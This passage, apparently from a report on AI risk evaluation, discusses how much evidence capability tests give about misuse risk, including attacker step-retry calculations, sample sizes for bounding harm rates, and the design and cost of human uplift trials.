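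How much protection this gives depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at single steps an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. Those 40 results cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only ten if the attacker keeps all earlier progress. The method also makes two assumptions that can't be checked with the test, which are that the attacker can't skip a step or find another route, and that the model is no more likely to pass a step in a real attack than it was in the test.

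For some claims, no affordable number of items is enough, and the developer needs other kinds of evidence. Kaur calculates that even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the harm rate is twice the acceptable rate rather than equal to it, if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

A human trial is worth its much higher cost when the main doubt is whether the test score predicts real harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Comparing the third condition with the first shows how much the AI helps people, and comparing it with the second shows whether people add anything or just pass on the model's answers.

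A trial can take months, and participants' time alone could cost $2 million on the earlier assumptions, so developers can't repeat one for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how a model's benchmark scores relate to how much it helps people. Developers could then use a new model's scores to predict how much it would help, and run another trial as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a set level. Few suitable trials exist so far, so the predictions would be rough, but each new trial would help developers interpret every later benchmark score.
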